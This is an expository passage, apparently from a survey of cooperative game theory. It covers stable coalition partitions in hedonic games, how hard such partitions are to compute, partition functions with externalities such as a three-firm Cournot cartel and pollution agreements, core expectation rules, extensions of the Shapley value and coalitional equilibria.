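
1. Find a top coalition among all the players and put it in the partition.
2. Remove its members and find a top coalition among those who remain.
3. Repeat until nobody is left.

To see that the resulting partition is stable, suppose a coalition S blocked it, and consider the first member of S to be removed. At that point all the members of S were still available. That member joined a coalition they like at least as much as S, so they have no reason to join S.

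Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer had used a stronger condition in 1988, under which all players rank coalitions on the same scale. Equal sharing meets this condition because everyone ranks coalitions by worth per member. In Maschler's game the procedure picks one of the pairs, worth 4 per member, and leaves the third player alone. The condition also holds for roommates who all want to share with whoever lives nearest. The two who live closest together pair up first, then the closest two among the rest.

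Restricting which coalitions may form can also ensure that a stable partition exists. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that if players belong to two sides and only pairs from opposite sides can form, a stable matching always exists. If any two players may pair up, cyclic preferences can again prevent a stable matching. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with four people who must share two rooms. Three of them have the cyclic preferences above, and all three like the fourth least. Whoever shares with the fourth can always find someone willing to swap.

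Even when stable matchings exist, the players may not reach them by themselves. Woeginger describes an example by Akihisa Tamura with four men and four women, in which five of the 24 possible matchings are stable. Suppose that blocking pairs get together one after another, and that their abandoned partners then pair up with each other. This process cycles forever from 16 of the 19 unstable matchings.

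The most useful condition for Nash stability concerns games with additive preferences, in which each player assigns a number to every other player and judges a coalition by the sum of these numbers over its other members. Such preferences cannot produce the exact three-player cycle, because someone who likes each of two partners must like having both even more. Woeginger gets a similar cycle with five players at a round table, who value their left neighbour at 2, their right neighbour at 1 and everyone else at −4. Any group of three or more contains someone who would rather be alone. If there are only pairs and single players, at least one player is alone, and the neighbour on that player's right would rather be with them than with a current partner or nobody.

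Suppose now that the values are symmetric, so that i and j assign each other the same number wᵢⱼ. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that a Nash-stable partition then always exists. The argument uses a potential, a single number that rises with every move that a player wants to make:

P(π) = the sum of wᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j who are in the same coalition of π.

When player i moves from coalition A to coalition B, the pairs that i formed in A drop out of the sum and the pairs that i forms in B enter it. All other pairs stay as they were. The potential therefore changes by

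(the sum of wᵢⱼ over B) − (the sum of wᵢⱼ over the other members of A),

which is exactly player i's own gain. Since P rises at every step and can take only finitely many values, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash-stable partition.

For example, let w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = 3 and w₂₃ = −4, and start from {1,2}, {3}, where P = 2. Player 1 gains 1 by leaving player 2 for player 3, which raises P to 3. Player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0, and joining players 1 and 3 would lower it to 2 − 4 = −2. No player can now gain by moving, so the partition {1,3}, {2} is Nash stable.

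Symmetry helps less when players can move as a group. Banerjee and colleagues found that additive preferences do not guarantee a core-stable partition, even under further strong conditions.

### How hard stable partitions are to find

Computer scientists study how hard it is to tell whether a given partition is stable and whether a game has any stable partition. Many versions of these problems are NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The difficulty also depends on how the input describes the preferences. If each player lists every coalition that they like at least as much as being alone, we can check whether a partition is core-stable by going through the lists. Coralio Ballester proved that, even with these lists, deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is still NP-complete.

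In additive games the input is much shorter, just n² numbers for n players, and both tasks become harder. Deciding whether any coalition blocks a given partition is now NP-complete. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder still. The added difficulty is that even a correctly guessed partition must still be checked against every possible coalition, and that check is itself hard.

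Moves by single players are easier to check, since each player has at most n options. But deciding whether an additive game has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete, and the same is true for individually stable and contractually Nash-stable partitions. With symmetric values, a Nash-stable partition always exists, but players following the improving moves in the potential argument may take exponentially many steps to reach one. Martin Gairing and Rahul Savani showed that finding one is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by successive improvements. For contractually individually stable partitions, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time in any additive game.

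A stable partition can be hard to find even when we know that one exists. Suppose that each player divides the others into friends and enemies. If players care first about having many friends and only then about having few enemies, we can quickly compute a core-stable partition by putting two players together whenever a chain of friendships leads from each to the other. If players care first about avoiding enemies, the pick-and-remove procedure still works, because everyone wants the largest possible group of mutual friends. But every core-stable partition contains a largest such group, and finding one is NP-hard.

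In altruistic hedonic games, players also take their friends' satisfaction into account. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completed the proof that checking whether a given partition is core stable is computationally hard in every version studied. Nobody has yet classified how hard it is to decide whether a core-stable partition exists.

Most of these results describe the worst case, often using carefully constructed games. Bullinger and Kraiczy instead studied typical large additive games, drawing every player's value for every other player independently from a uniform distribution centred on zero. As the number of players grows, the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists tends to zero. But a fast algorithm finds a partition that is both individually stable and contractually Nash stable with probability tending to one. It builds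 coalitions whose size grows like the logarithm of the number of players, large enough that some member will almost certainly object to any arrival or departure. So in these games, letting members veto either arrivals or departures is usually enough for a stable partition to exist. The result depends on the values averaging zero. If they tend to be positive, the grand coalition is very likely to be Nash stable.

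### When players rank whole partitions

Players often care how outsiders are grouped. For example, a sports team's prospects depend on how talent is spread across its rivals. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, let each player rank whole partitions. A group that considers leaving must then predict what everyone else will do. The paper assumes myopic expectations, one of several possible rules, under which the abandoned partners end up alone and all other coalitions stay as they are.

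In their three-player example, the grand coalition is not available, and the players rank the remaining partitions as follows.

| Rank | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,3}, {2} | {1,2}, {3} | {2,3}, {1} |
| 2 | {1,2}, {3} | {2,3}, {1} | {1,3}, {2} |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1} | {1,3}, {2} | {1,2}, {3} |
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |

Players 2 and 3 block {1,3}, {2}, because both prefer {2,3}, {1}. Players 1 and 2 block {2,3}, {1}, and players 1 and 3 block {1,2}, {3}. Any pair blocks the partition in which everyone is alone, so no partition is stable. If the grand coalition were available and everyone ranked it second, it would be the only stable partition, because each pair would contain someone who preferred to stay in the grand coalition.

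A player who is alone would rather the other two were together, but this externality does not cause the instability. The players' preferences over their own coalitions form the earlier cycle in the opposite direction: player 1 prefers player 3 to player 2, player 2 prefers player 1 to player 3, and player 3 prefers player 2 to player 1.

Bonifacio and colleagues give a condition under which stable partitions exist. There must be a set of partitions that every player ranks above all others, though players may disagree about the order within the set. For any two partitions π and π′ in the set, some coalition in π but not in π′ must unanimously prefer π to π′. The partitions in the set are then exactly those that no group can block, even if its members may form several new coalitions among themselves.

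The proof starts with partitions outside the set, which are unstable because all the players together would move to one inside it. Now suppose that a group wanted to move within the set from π to π′. Some coalition in π would have to break up, although all its members prefer π. Under myopic expectations, a coalition breaks up only if at least one of its members takes part in the move, and that member would refuse. The three-player example fails the condition. Everyone ranks the three partitions with a pair above the fourth, but players 1 and 3 do not both prefer {1,3}, {2} to {2,3}, {1}, for instance, and player 2 does not prefer it either.

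The condition is very demanding if players care first about their own coalition and use the rest of the partition only to break ties. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the set can then contain only one partition, so everyone must agree on what is best. A more useful result for such players is that ignoring how outsiders are grouped gives an ordinary hedonic game with exactly the same blocking moves between partitions. The top-coalition property and other conditions for hedonic games therefore guarantee stability here too. In a five-player example, swapping two partitions in one player's ranking breaks this correspondence and creates a new stable partition.

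### Learning preferences from data, and belonging to several groups

All these methods assume that we know the players' preferences. Each player can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, or 524,288 with 20 players, so we usually cannot ask about all of them. Jakub Sliwinski and Yair Zick proposed learning from a sample of coalitions instead. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), which applies their approach to groups of artificial neurons in a transformer network, states the goal as finding a partition π such that

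the probability that a randomly drawn coalition S blocks π < ε,

where S comes from the same distribution as the sample. The definition tolerates blocking coalitions as long as they are rare in that distribution, even if the players could easily find them.

Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, studies a version in which players may also belong to several coalitions at once, in which case the outcome is no longer a partition. For example, a consulting firm may want to assign its staff to projects using only records of past projects. Each consultant may join several of k possible teams, and two consultants may work well together in one team but badly in another. Earlier models of overlapping coalitions mostly concerned task allocation, or games with money in which groups could deviate. Cohen considers Nash stability without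 money, where a single player may change the whole set of teams they belong to.

If any two players value each other equally within each team, the potential argument still works. The potential is now the sum of wᵢⱼ over all pairs of players on the same team. When a player changes teams, only the pairs that include that player are affected, so the potential again changes by exactly that player's gain. A Nash-stable assignment therefore always exists, and the difficulty is finding one from the records.

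Cohen's algorithm estimates how much each pair of players benefits from working together in each team, with a margin of error that shrinks as the pair appears more often in the records. It then searches for an assignment, possibly a randomised one, in which nobody could gain much by moving. As a precaution, it uses the high end of the margin for what players could get by moving and the low end for what they get now. With M records, the largest remaining gain from moving shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, apart from a small error in the final optimisation, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

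This works only if the records include, for a Nash-stable assignment, each team at every size it could have after one player moves. Cohen shows that missing even one of these sizes can make learning impossible. In the proof, two games with six players and two teams produce identical records, because the records show the first team only with 2, 4 or 5 members. The stable assignments put 2 or 6 players in that team in one game, and 5 in the other. Any algorithm, however many records it has, must fail on at least one of the games, leaving some player able to gain at least ½.

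If the records contain only each player's total satisfaction, rather than how the player got on with each colleague, covering the right team sizes is no longer enough. The records must also be varied enough to separate the effects of different colleagues.

In simulations with 5 to 25 players, the algorithm came close to Nash stability when the records came from random assignments, but not when only one player's choices varied across the records.

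## When a coalition's worth depends on how the others are grouped

Bonifacio and colleagues let players rank whole partitions. When payoffs are in money, the corresponding tool is the partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963. It assigns a worth v(S; π) to each coalition S in each partition π that contains S. A three-player game has 10 of these values: one for the grand coalition, one for each of the three pairs, and two for each single player, because the other two may be together or apart. A ten-player game has 562,595, about 550 times as many as a characteristic function for ten players.

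If v(S; π) is the same for every partition that contains S, the game has no externalities and the partition function reduces to a characteristic function. De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, call externalities positive if a coalition never loses when outsiders merge, and negative if it never gains. Some games fit neither description, because a merger can help one coalition outside it and hurt another.

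### A cartel of three firms

Three firms sell the same product at the same constant unit cost. The price falls by 1 for each extra unit on the market, and the price at which demand disappears exceeds the unit cost by 12. If the firms produce Q units in total, each unit earns a profit of 12 − Q. The members of a coalition choose their total output to maximise their joint profit, taking everyone else's output as given, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of competition. This is one way to derive a partition function from a strategic game.

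If the other coalitions produce R, a coalition that produces q earns q(12 − R − q), which is largest when q = (12 − R)/2. With k coalitions in the market, they all produce 12/(k + 1), and the profit per unit is also 12/(k + 1). So

v(S; π) = (12/(k + 1))², where k is the number of coalitions in π.

| Partition | Each coalition earns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three firms in one cartel | 36 | 36 |
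| A pair and an outsider | 16 | 32 |
| Three separate firms | 9 | 27 |

Abe and Funaki (2018) point out in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* that only the number of coalitions matters in such markets. With equal and constant costs, a pair of firms can do nothing that a single firm could not, so the pair and the outsider both earn 16, though unequal costs would change this.

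The externality is positive. When two firms merge, they cut their joint output from 6 to 4, the price rises, and the outsider's profit goes from 9 to 16. The merging firms lose, because they earned 18 in total before the merger and earn 16 after it. The game is therefore not superadditive, although the full cartel earns more than the firms' total profit under any other partition.

### Why superadditivity is no longer enough

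Without externalities, superadditivity guarantees that no partition earns more than the grand coalition. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, showed that this guarantee fails with externalities. Suppose three players earn 4 each when they are all separate. If two of them merge, the pair earns 8 and the player left out earns only 1. All three together earn 10. No merger lowers the merging players' combined earnings, since the first leaves the pair's total at 8 and the second raises the total for all three from 9 to 10. Yet the players earn 12 when separate and only 10 in the grand coalition, because the first merger reduces the outsider's earnings by 3 and the second adds back only 1.

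If no merger hurts the merging players, the grand coalition can earn less than another coalition structure only when some externality is negative. With positive externalities, no merger lowers the players' total worth, so the grand coalition earns at least as much as any other structure.

Hafalir's remedy is a stronger condition modelled on convexity, which in ordinary games means that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. For three players it includes superadditivity and also requires, for example,

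v({1,2,3}) + v({2}; all separate) ≥ v({1,2}) + v({2,3}).

By superadditivity, each pair earns at least what its members earn when all players are separate. Player 2 appears in both pairs, so subtracting player 2's separate worth once leaves v({1,2,3}) at least as large as the sum of the three separate worths. The example fails the condition because 10 + 4 is less than 8 + 8. Hafalir also proved that the condition makes a suitably defined core non-empty.

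Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, strengthen the definition of superadditivity by comparing coalitions across different partitions. For example, if player 1 earns 4 when all three players are separate, and players 2 and 3 earn 8 when they are together, the grand coalition must earn at least 4 + 8 = 12, even though those two outcomes cannot occur at the same time. Any game that meets this definition has an efficient grand coalition. Their matching version of convexity can hold only in games where mergers among outsiders never help a coalition, so it does not apply to cartels.

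### The core needs a prediction about outsiders

Suppose the three firms have formed a full cartel and are dividing the 36. Firm 1 considers leaving. It would earn 16 if the other two stayed together and 9 if they separated, so whether it can block a division depends on what it expects them to do. Every definition of the core for such games therefore includes an expectation rule. The table applies the main rules to the cartel.

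| What the leavers expect | One firm leaving expects | Two firms leaving expect | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders choose the most harmful outputs | 0 | 0 | Any division with no negative payoffs |
| Outsiders choose the most harmful partition | 9 | 16 | Every firm gets at least 9 |
| Outsiders split into single firms | 9 | 16 | Every firm gets at least 9 |
| Outsiders stay together | 16 | 16 | Empty |
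| Outsiders choose their own stable response | 9 | 16 | Every firm gets at least 9 |
| Leavers set output first, and outsiders respond separately | 12 | 18 | Only (12, 12, 12) |

The rule in the first row goes back to Robert Aumann's work in 1959. In one version, a coalition's worth is what it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. In the other, it is the least that outsiders can hold the coalition to when it sees their actions before choosing its own. Both versions give zero in the cartel, because the outsiders can flood the market until the price falls to the unit cost. The rule includes this threat even though flooding would leave the outsiders with nothing too, so it allows a division in which one firm takes all 36.

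Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed a less hostile alternative in their work on pollution in the 1990s. The members who leave act together as a coalition, each outsider acts alone, and everyone pursues their own profit, so any loss the coalition suffers is a side effect. In *Cores of games with positive externalities* (2010), Chander proves that a coalition expects at least as much under this rule as under either worst-case version. Under this rule and the less cautious worst-case version, the coalition gives its best reply to what the outsiders do, and outsiders pursuing their own profit cannot hurt it more than outsiders trying to hurt it. Higher expectations make blocking easier, so the core is smaller.

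For the cartel, the core under the singletons rule is non-empty with any number n of identical firms. If s of them leave, there will be n − s + 1 coalitions, and the leavers will earn 144/(n − s + 2)². An equal division of the 36 gives them 36s/n, which is at least as much when

s(n − s + 2)² ≥ 4n.

As s goes from 1 to n, the left side either falls throughout or rises and then falls, so it is smallest at s = 1 or s = n. It equals (n + 1)² at s = 1 and 4n at s = n, and both values are at least 4n. Chander proves a more general result for oligopolies and concludes that such an industry will become a monopoly unless the law prevents it.

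Under the stay-together rule, each of the three firms expects 16 from leaving. Together they would need at least 48 to stay, but only 36 is available, so the core is empty. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz studied this rule in 1983, and Eric Maskin later used it. When externalities are positive, it is the most optimistic rule about which partition will form, and the singletons rule is the most pessimistic. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues observe that any plausible core must lie between the cores for the most optimistic and the most pessimistic predictions of the partition. In the cartel, these are the empty set and the set of all divisions that give each firm at least 9.

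The last row of the table uses a rule from Sergio Currarini and Marco Marini, in which the leavers also move first. If a single leaver produces q, the two others each respond with (12 − q)/3, so the leaver earns q(12 − q)/3. Its best choice is q = 6, which earns it 12. Giving each of the three firms 12 uses up the 36 exactly, so equal division is the only one that gives no firm or pair a reason to leave. Neither this 12 nor the zeros in the first row appear in the partition function, because both rules change how the firms compete as well as how they are grouped.

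Abe and Funaki study a rule under which nobody reacts when firms leave a coalition. For firms leaving a full cartel, this is the same as expecting the others to stay together, but the rule can also be applied to other partitions. In the three-firm market, no partition is stable under this rule. One firm leaves the full cartel to earn 16. The remaining two average 8 each and can get 9 by separating, so at least one of them wants to leave. Three separate firms earn 9 each, and all gain by merging again. The cycle suggests that a rule which ignores reactions is of little use for prediction here, since each move prompts another.

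### Letting the outsiders choose

The rules so far fix the outsiders' behaviour in advance, while the recursive core derives it from what the outsiders would want. Kóczy (2007), in *A recursive core for partition function form games*, and Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström, in a 2003 article, developed versions of it. Once a coalition has left, the remaining players face a smaller game, and the coalition expects an outcome in the core of that game. We find the recursive core by solving the games with one remaining player, then those with two, and so on up to the full set.

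Suppose firm 1 leaves the cartel. Firms 2 and 3 can then earn 16 together or 9 each apart. No division of 16 gives both at least 9, so they separate. Firm 1 therefore expects 9. The full cartel is stable as long as every firm gets at least 9.

In the public-goods example from the first section, by contrast, the two players left behind do better by continuing to cooperate, so each player can count on getting 16 by leaving. Three such demands again exceed the 36 available, and this time the recursive core is empty. The singletons rule would predict full cooperation because it assumes that the remaining two separate, even though they each lose 1 by doing so.

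Chander uses a repeated game to explain why abandoned players might stay apart. In each period, players decide whether to form a coalition, and they play again only if no coalition forms. In the public-goods example, two abandoned players who form a pair get 7 each and let the leaver free-ride. If they stay apart, they get 6 each for now, but the leaver also gets only 6 and has a reason to come back, after which all three can get 12 each. Chander shows that when the core under the singletons rule is non-empty, abandoned players refuse to cooperate in equilibrium, and the grand coalition forms. The argument depends on a pair being unable to reopen negotiations with the leaver once it has formed, since otherwise the two players would have less reason to stay apart.

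Even in the cartel example, the singletons rule and the recursive core agree only when there are few firms. Suppose one of six firms leaves. If the other five all separate, each earns 144/49, or about 2.9, for a total of 14.7. They do better as one cartel, which earns 16, or as a trio and a pair, which earn 9 each for a total of 18. The leaver can therefore expect at least 9, more than the 6 it would get from an equal division of the full cartel's 36. Giving all six firms at least 9 would take at least 54, so the recursive core is empty. Under the singletons rule, equal division remains stable because a firm that left would earn only about 2.9.

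The recursive core can also select an inefficient partition, as Huang and Sjöström (2010) emphasise in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*. Suppose that competition law forbids the three firms to form a full cartel but allows pairs. A pair and an outsider would earn 32 in total, and three separate firms only 27. But a pair would have 16 to share, and each member could earn 9 if all three firms stayed separate, so the only stable partition is three separate firms. The outsider would gain 7 from the merger and the pair would lose 2, but the outsider cannot pay the pair to merge because the model allows no payments between coalitions.

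The recursive method also has difficulty when the remaining players have no stable response. Huang and Sjöström describe a four-player game, suggested by Debraj Ray, in which player 1 leaves and the game among the other three has an empty core. The method then cannot determine player 1's payoff, even though player 1 would get 5 whatever the others did. Kóczy's definition lets the players who leave assume the best or the worst case when the remaining players' core is empty, and either assumption gives the sensible answer of 5.

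The core is generally larger when players are more cautious about leaving. In *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja*, Kóczy (2019) derives many of the known relations between these cores from a single model of players who dislike the risk of leaving. One familiar relation, that the optimistic core lies inside the optimistic version of the recursive core, is not robust.

### Uncertain leavers

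When there are many outsiders, a departing coalition may be unable to work out their stable response. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (2012) therefore models Cournot firms that cannot deduce which partition the outsiders will form. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, extend the approach to symmetric games in general. A departing coalition assigns a probability to each possible partition of the outsiders and compares its expected worth with what it gets in the grand coalition. The singletons and stay-together rules are special cases in which one partition has probability 1.

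In the three-firm cartel, let p be the probability that the two remaining firms stay together after one leaves. A single leaver expects 16p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 7p. The cartel can give all three firms at least this much from its total of 36 only if 9 + 7p ≤ 12, so the core is non-empty exactly when p ≤ 3/7. A firm could therefore believe the others have up to a 43% chance of staying together and still accept an equal share.

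Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give conditions that keep the core non-empty as players are added. Suppose externalities are positive and extra players never reduce the worth of the grand coalition. Going from n to n + 1 players then leaves an equal share at no less than n/(n + 1) of its former size. If what a coalition expects from leaving falls to n/(n + 1) of its former size or less, a coalition that had no reason to leave before the new player joined still has none. For instance, if a firm expected 12 from leaving in the three-firm market, the condition requires that it expect at most 9 with four firms, which is an equal share of 36.

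Leavers must therefore grow less hopeful that outsiders will form large groups. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify this by the difficulty of coordinating many people. But their framework allows false beliefs. In the six-firm cartel, a firm would stay if it expected the others to scatter, but leave if it worked out their stable response. The result identifies which beliefs keep everyone together but gives no evidence about what players believe.

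### An application to pollution

Pollution agreements raise the same issue because a country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it joins them. In *The w-value*, Fan and Wang (2025) model polluters who each earn revenue from their own emissions and suffer damage from the total. They propose a single division of the gains from full cooperation and prove that it lies in the core under the singletons rule.

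The division works like a permit market. Each polluter receives permits for the emissions it would choose without an agreement. Polluters who cut their emissions sell permits at a price equal to the damage that one more unit of pollution does to everyone combined. Each polluter also pays for the cleaner environment, at a rate equal to its own damage from one more unit. These payments exactly cover the permit purchases.

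In a numerical example with four polluters, total emissions fall from 1.38 to 0.45, and total welfare rises from 24.3 to 33.5. Polluter 1 makes the largest cut, from 1.18 to 0.25. It receives about 5.6 for its permits and pays about 0.8 for the reduction in pollution. Fan and Wang also computed equilibrium welfare for all 15 partitions, so we can test their division, the w-value, under other expectation rules.

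| Polluter | w-value | Leaves, and the others separate | Leaves, and the others stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Total | 33.5 | 24.3 | 37.2 |

No single polluter gains by leaving if the others then separate, and Fan and Wang confirm that no pair or trio does either. If the others stay together, polluters 2, 3 and 4 would each leave. No other way of dividing the 33.5 would prevent this, because the four polluters would together demand 37.2.

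Fan and Wang prefer the singletons rule partly because countries join environmental agreements voluntarily and may leave freely. But one country's freedom to leave does not mean the remaining members will dissolve their agreement. If polluter 2 left, the other three would earn 26.9 if they stayed together and only 21.7 if they separated.

They set aside the recursive core because it would take too much computation. A deeper problem is that in their example, Huang and Sjöström's version of the recursive core does not exist. Under the recursive method, after polluter 2 leaves, polluters 1, 3 and 4 could get 14.6, 3.9 and 10.4 by leaving one another. These demands total 28.9, more than the three can earn in any partition, so they have no stable response. The stability of the agreement thus depends heavily on a prediction that the example gives little reason to accept.

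### Many Shapley values

The Shapley value averages a player's contributions, but with externalities a contribution has no single definition. In the cartel, firms 1 and 2 earn 16 as a pair. If firm 1 leaves and stays alone, firm 2 earns 9, so firm 1's contribution is 7. If firm 1 leaves and joins firm 3, firm 2 earns 16, so firm 1's contribution is 0.

Roger Myerson proposed the first extension of the Shapley value to partition functions in 1977. De Clippel and Serrano give two three-player examples in which it behaves oddly. In both, the grand coalition is worth 1, and player 1 can earn 1 alone, but only under one grouping of players 2 and 3. All other worths are 0. If players 2 and 3 must be together for player 1 to earn this, Myerson's value is (1, 0, 0). If they must be apart, it is (0, ½, ½), so player 1 gets nothing despite being the only player who can earn anything alone.

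De Clippel and Serrano start instead from H. Peyton Young's account of the Shapley value. Young showed that it is the only rule that divides v(N) exactly, ignores players' names, and makes each payoff depend only on that player's own contributions. With externalities, they split the effect of a departure in two. The intrinsic contribution is what a coalition loses when a player leaves and stays alone. Any further change when that player joins another coalition is an externality. If payoffs may depend on both parts, many rules satisfy Young's conditions. If they may depend only on intrinsic contributions, exactly one does. De Clippel and Serrano call it the externality-free value. It is the Shapley value of the characteristic function

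v*(S) = v(S; everyone outside S is alone).

This is the singletons rule again, now used to share payoffs rather than to test stability. In a three-player game, the worth of player 1 when players 2 and 3 are together does not affect any payoff. It is not part of any contribution by player 2 or player 3, so it cannot change their payoffs. The three payoffs must add up to v(N), which does not depend on that worth either, so player 1's payoff cannot depend on it.

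De Clippel and Serrano do not recommend ignoring externalities altogether. They use the externality-free value as a reference point and ask how far a reasonable rule could depart from it. Their extra condition is monotonicity: if all of a player's contributions rise, including those that involve externalities, the player's payoff must not fall. With three players, let εᵢ be the amount that player i gains, when alone, if the other two join up. The highest payoff that a monotonic rule can give player i is

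the externality-free payoff + [max(0, εᵢ − εⱼ) + max(0, εᵢ − εₖ)] / 6,

and the lowest replaces each maximum with a minimum. Only differences between the players' externalities matter.

The illustrations use a game of Maskin's in which three players together earn 24, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 12, 13 and 14. A player alone gets 9 if the other two cooperate and 0 otherwise. Because all three benefit equally from a pair formed by the others, the upper and lower bounds on each player's payoff coincide, and every rule that meets the conditions gives them 7.5, 8 and 8.5 respectively. If only player 1 can free-ride, players 2 and 3 each get 0 alone even when the other two cooperate. The externality-free value is unchanged, but player 1 may now get anything from 7.5 to 10.5, player 2 from 6.5 to 8, and player 3 from 7 to 8.5.

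In the two examples with odd results, the bounds give player 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, so both of Myerson's answers fall outside them. The externality-free value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when player 1 needs the others together and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) when player 1 needs them apart. For games with more than three players, de Clippel and Serrano do not know how tight their bounds are.

Inés Macho-Stadler, David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein instead average a coalition's worth over the possible partitions of the outsiders. The two approaches can differ sharply in large games. Suppose that 101 players earn 1 together, that player 1 can also earn 1 alone if all the others are separate, and that every other worth is 0. Averaging gives that partition a tiny weight, so everyone gets almost exactly 1/101. The externality-free value gives player 1 twice that. De Clippel and Serrano find nearly equal payoffs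 counterintuitive when only one player can earn anything without the rest. One could reply that 100 people are unlikely to all stay separate. The choice between the values, like the choice between the cores, therefore depends partly on how outsiders would behave. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) studies the averaging value, now known as the MPW solution.

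A rule for sharing payoffs can also affect which partition forms. De Clippel and Serrano first let players choose their coalitions, then apply the value inside each one. Maskin's game with three free-riders has the following payoffs.

| Partition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| {2}, {1,3} | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| {3}, {1,2} | 6 | 6 | 9 |
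| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player would most like to be the outsider. If players leave only when they would gain no matter how the others responded, the grand coalition is stable, and so is every partition into a pair and a single player. But a player who can commit to staying alone before the others choose will do so, because the other two will then form a pair and get 6 or more each rather than nothing. The three players then get at most 23 in total, instead of the grand coalition's 24.

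To check that the externality is responsible, de Clippel and Serrano change the game so that a player alone always gets 0. The payoffs in the grand coalition stay the same, but the grand coalition is now every player's first choice. In the original game, no division of the 24 would keep all three players in the grand coalition if each expected 9 from leaving, because they would need 27 in total.

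## Coalitions as the players of a strategic game

Maskin's game specifies what each coalition earns in each partition, but not its members' actions. The cartel's worths, by contrast, came from a game in which firms choose how much to produce. We can derive a partition function from any strategic game in the same way, by fixing a partition, letting each coalition choose all its members' actions, and looking for a Nash equilibrium among the coalitions.

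Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen, in *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*, define this precisely. Let uᵢ(x) be player i's payoff when the players' actions are x. Then x is a coalitional equilibrium for the partition π if, for every coalition S in π,

the sum of uᵢ(x) over S ≥ the sum of uᵢ(x with the members of S switching to any other joint action) over S.

If each player is a coalition of one, each sum has one term and the condition is Nash's. If π contains only the grand coalition, there are no outsiders, so the equilibria are the actions that maximise the players' total payoff.

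A three-player public good game illustrates the cases in between. Each player can choose to contribute, which takes 1 from the contributor and gives 0.6 to every player, including the contributor. A contribution therefore returns 0.6 to a lone player, 1.2 to a pair and 1.8 to all three, so coalitions of two or more contribute and single players do not.

| Partition | Who contributes | Payoffs | Total |
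|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| {1}, {2,3} | Players 2 and 3 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.6 |
| {1,2,3} | Everyone | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 |

The payoffs apply when members of a coalition do not pay each other. If members can pay each other, the equilibrium determines only the coalition's total payoff. Ray and Vohra's 2025 bargaining solution adds bargaining within each coalition over how to divide that total.

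### When a coalitional equilibrium exists

If the players have finitely many actions, so do the coalitions, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium as long as each coalition may randomise over its joint actions. With continuous actions and no randomising, a game can have a Nash equilibrium when each player acts alone but no coalitional equilibrium for some other partition of the players.

For example, suppose three players choose numbers a, b and c between −1 and 1. Players 1 and 2 each get ab − (a + b)c/2, and player 3 gets (a + b)c. If each player acts alone, a = b = c = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 form a coalition, it earns 2ab − (a + b)c. The coalition does best with a = b = −1 if c is positive, with a = b = 1 if c is negative, and with either if c is zero. But player 3 wants c to have the same sign as a + b, so whichever joint action the coalition chooses, player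 3's reply makes it want to switch to the other, and there is no equilibrium. There is one if the coalition can toss a coin between the two joint actions, because player 3 then has no reason to prefer either sign.

Each player's payoff in this example is linear in that player's own action. This is enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium when players act alone, but not when coalitions control several actions. Finus and colleagues give a simple condition that guarantees an equilibrium for every partition. Each action must come from a closed, bounded interval, and each payoff must be continuous and concave in all the actions together. Concavity means that the payoff from the average of two action profiles is at least the average of their payoffs.

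To assign a coalition a single worth, we also need every equilibrium to give it the same total payoff. Finus and colleagues prove that in Cournot markets with a common price and bounded outputs, each partition has exactly one equilibrium if marginal costs rise with output and the price falls at a constant or increasing rate. With constant unit costs, as in the three-firm cartel, each coalition's total output is still unique, but its members can split the production in any way.

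### Coalitions whose members cannot pay each other

Without side payments, a coalition has no obvious total to maximise. One option is to require that no other joint action would make all its members better off. This is a weak test. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual silence passes it and gives each suspect 3, but the outcomes in which one suspect gets 4 and the other gets 0 also pass.

*The Hybrid Solutions of an n-Person Game* (Zhao, 1990) uses a stricter test. With the outsiders' actions held fixed, the members of a coalition play a smaller game among themselves. Their joint action must be in the core of that game, so that no subgroup can guarantee all its members more by acting on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with one coalition, only mutual silence passes, because a suspect who would get 0 can guarantee 1 by confessing.

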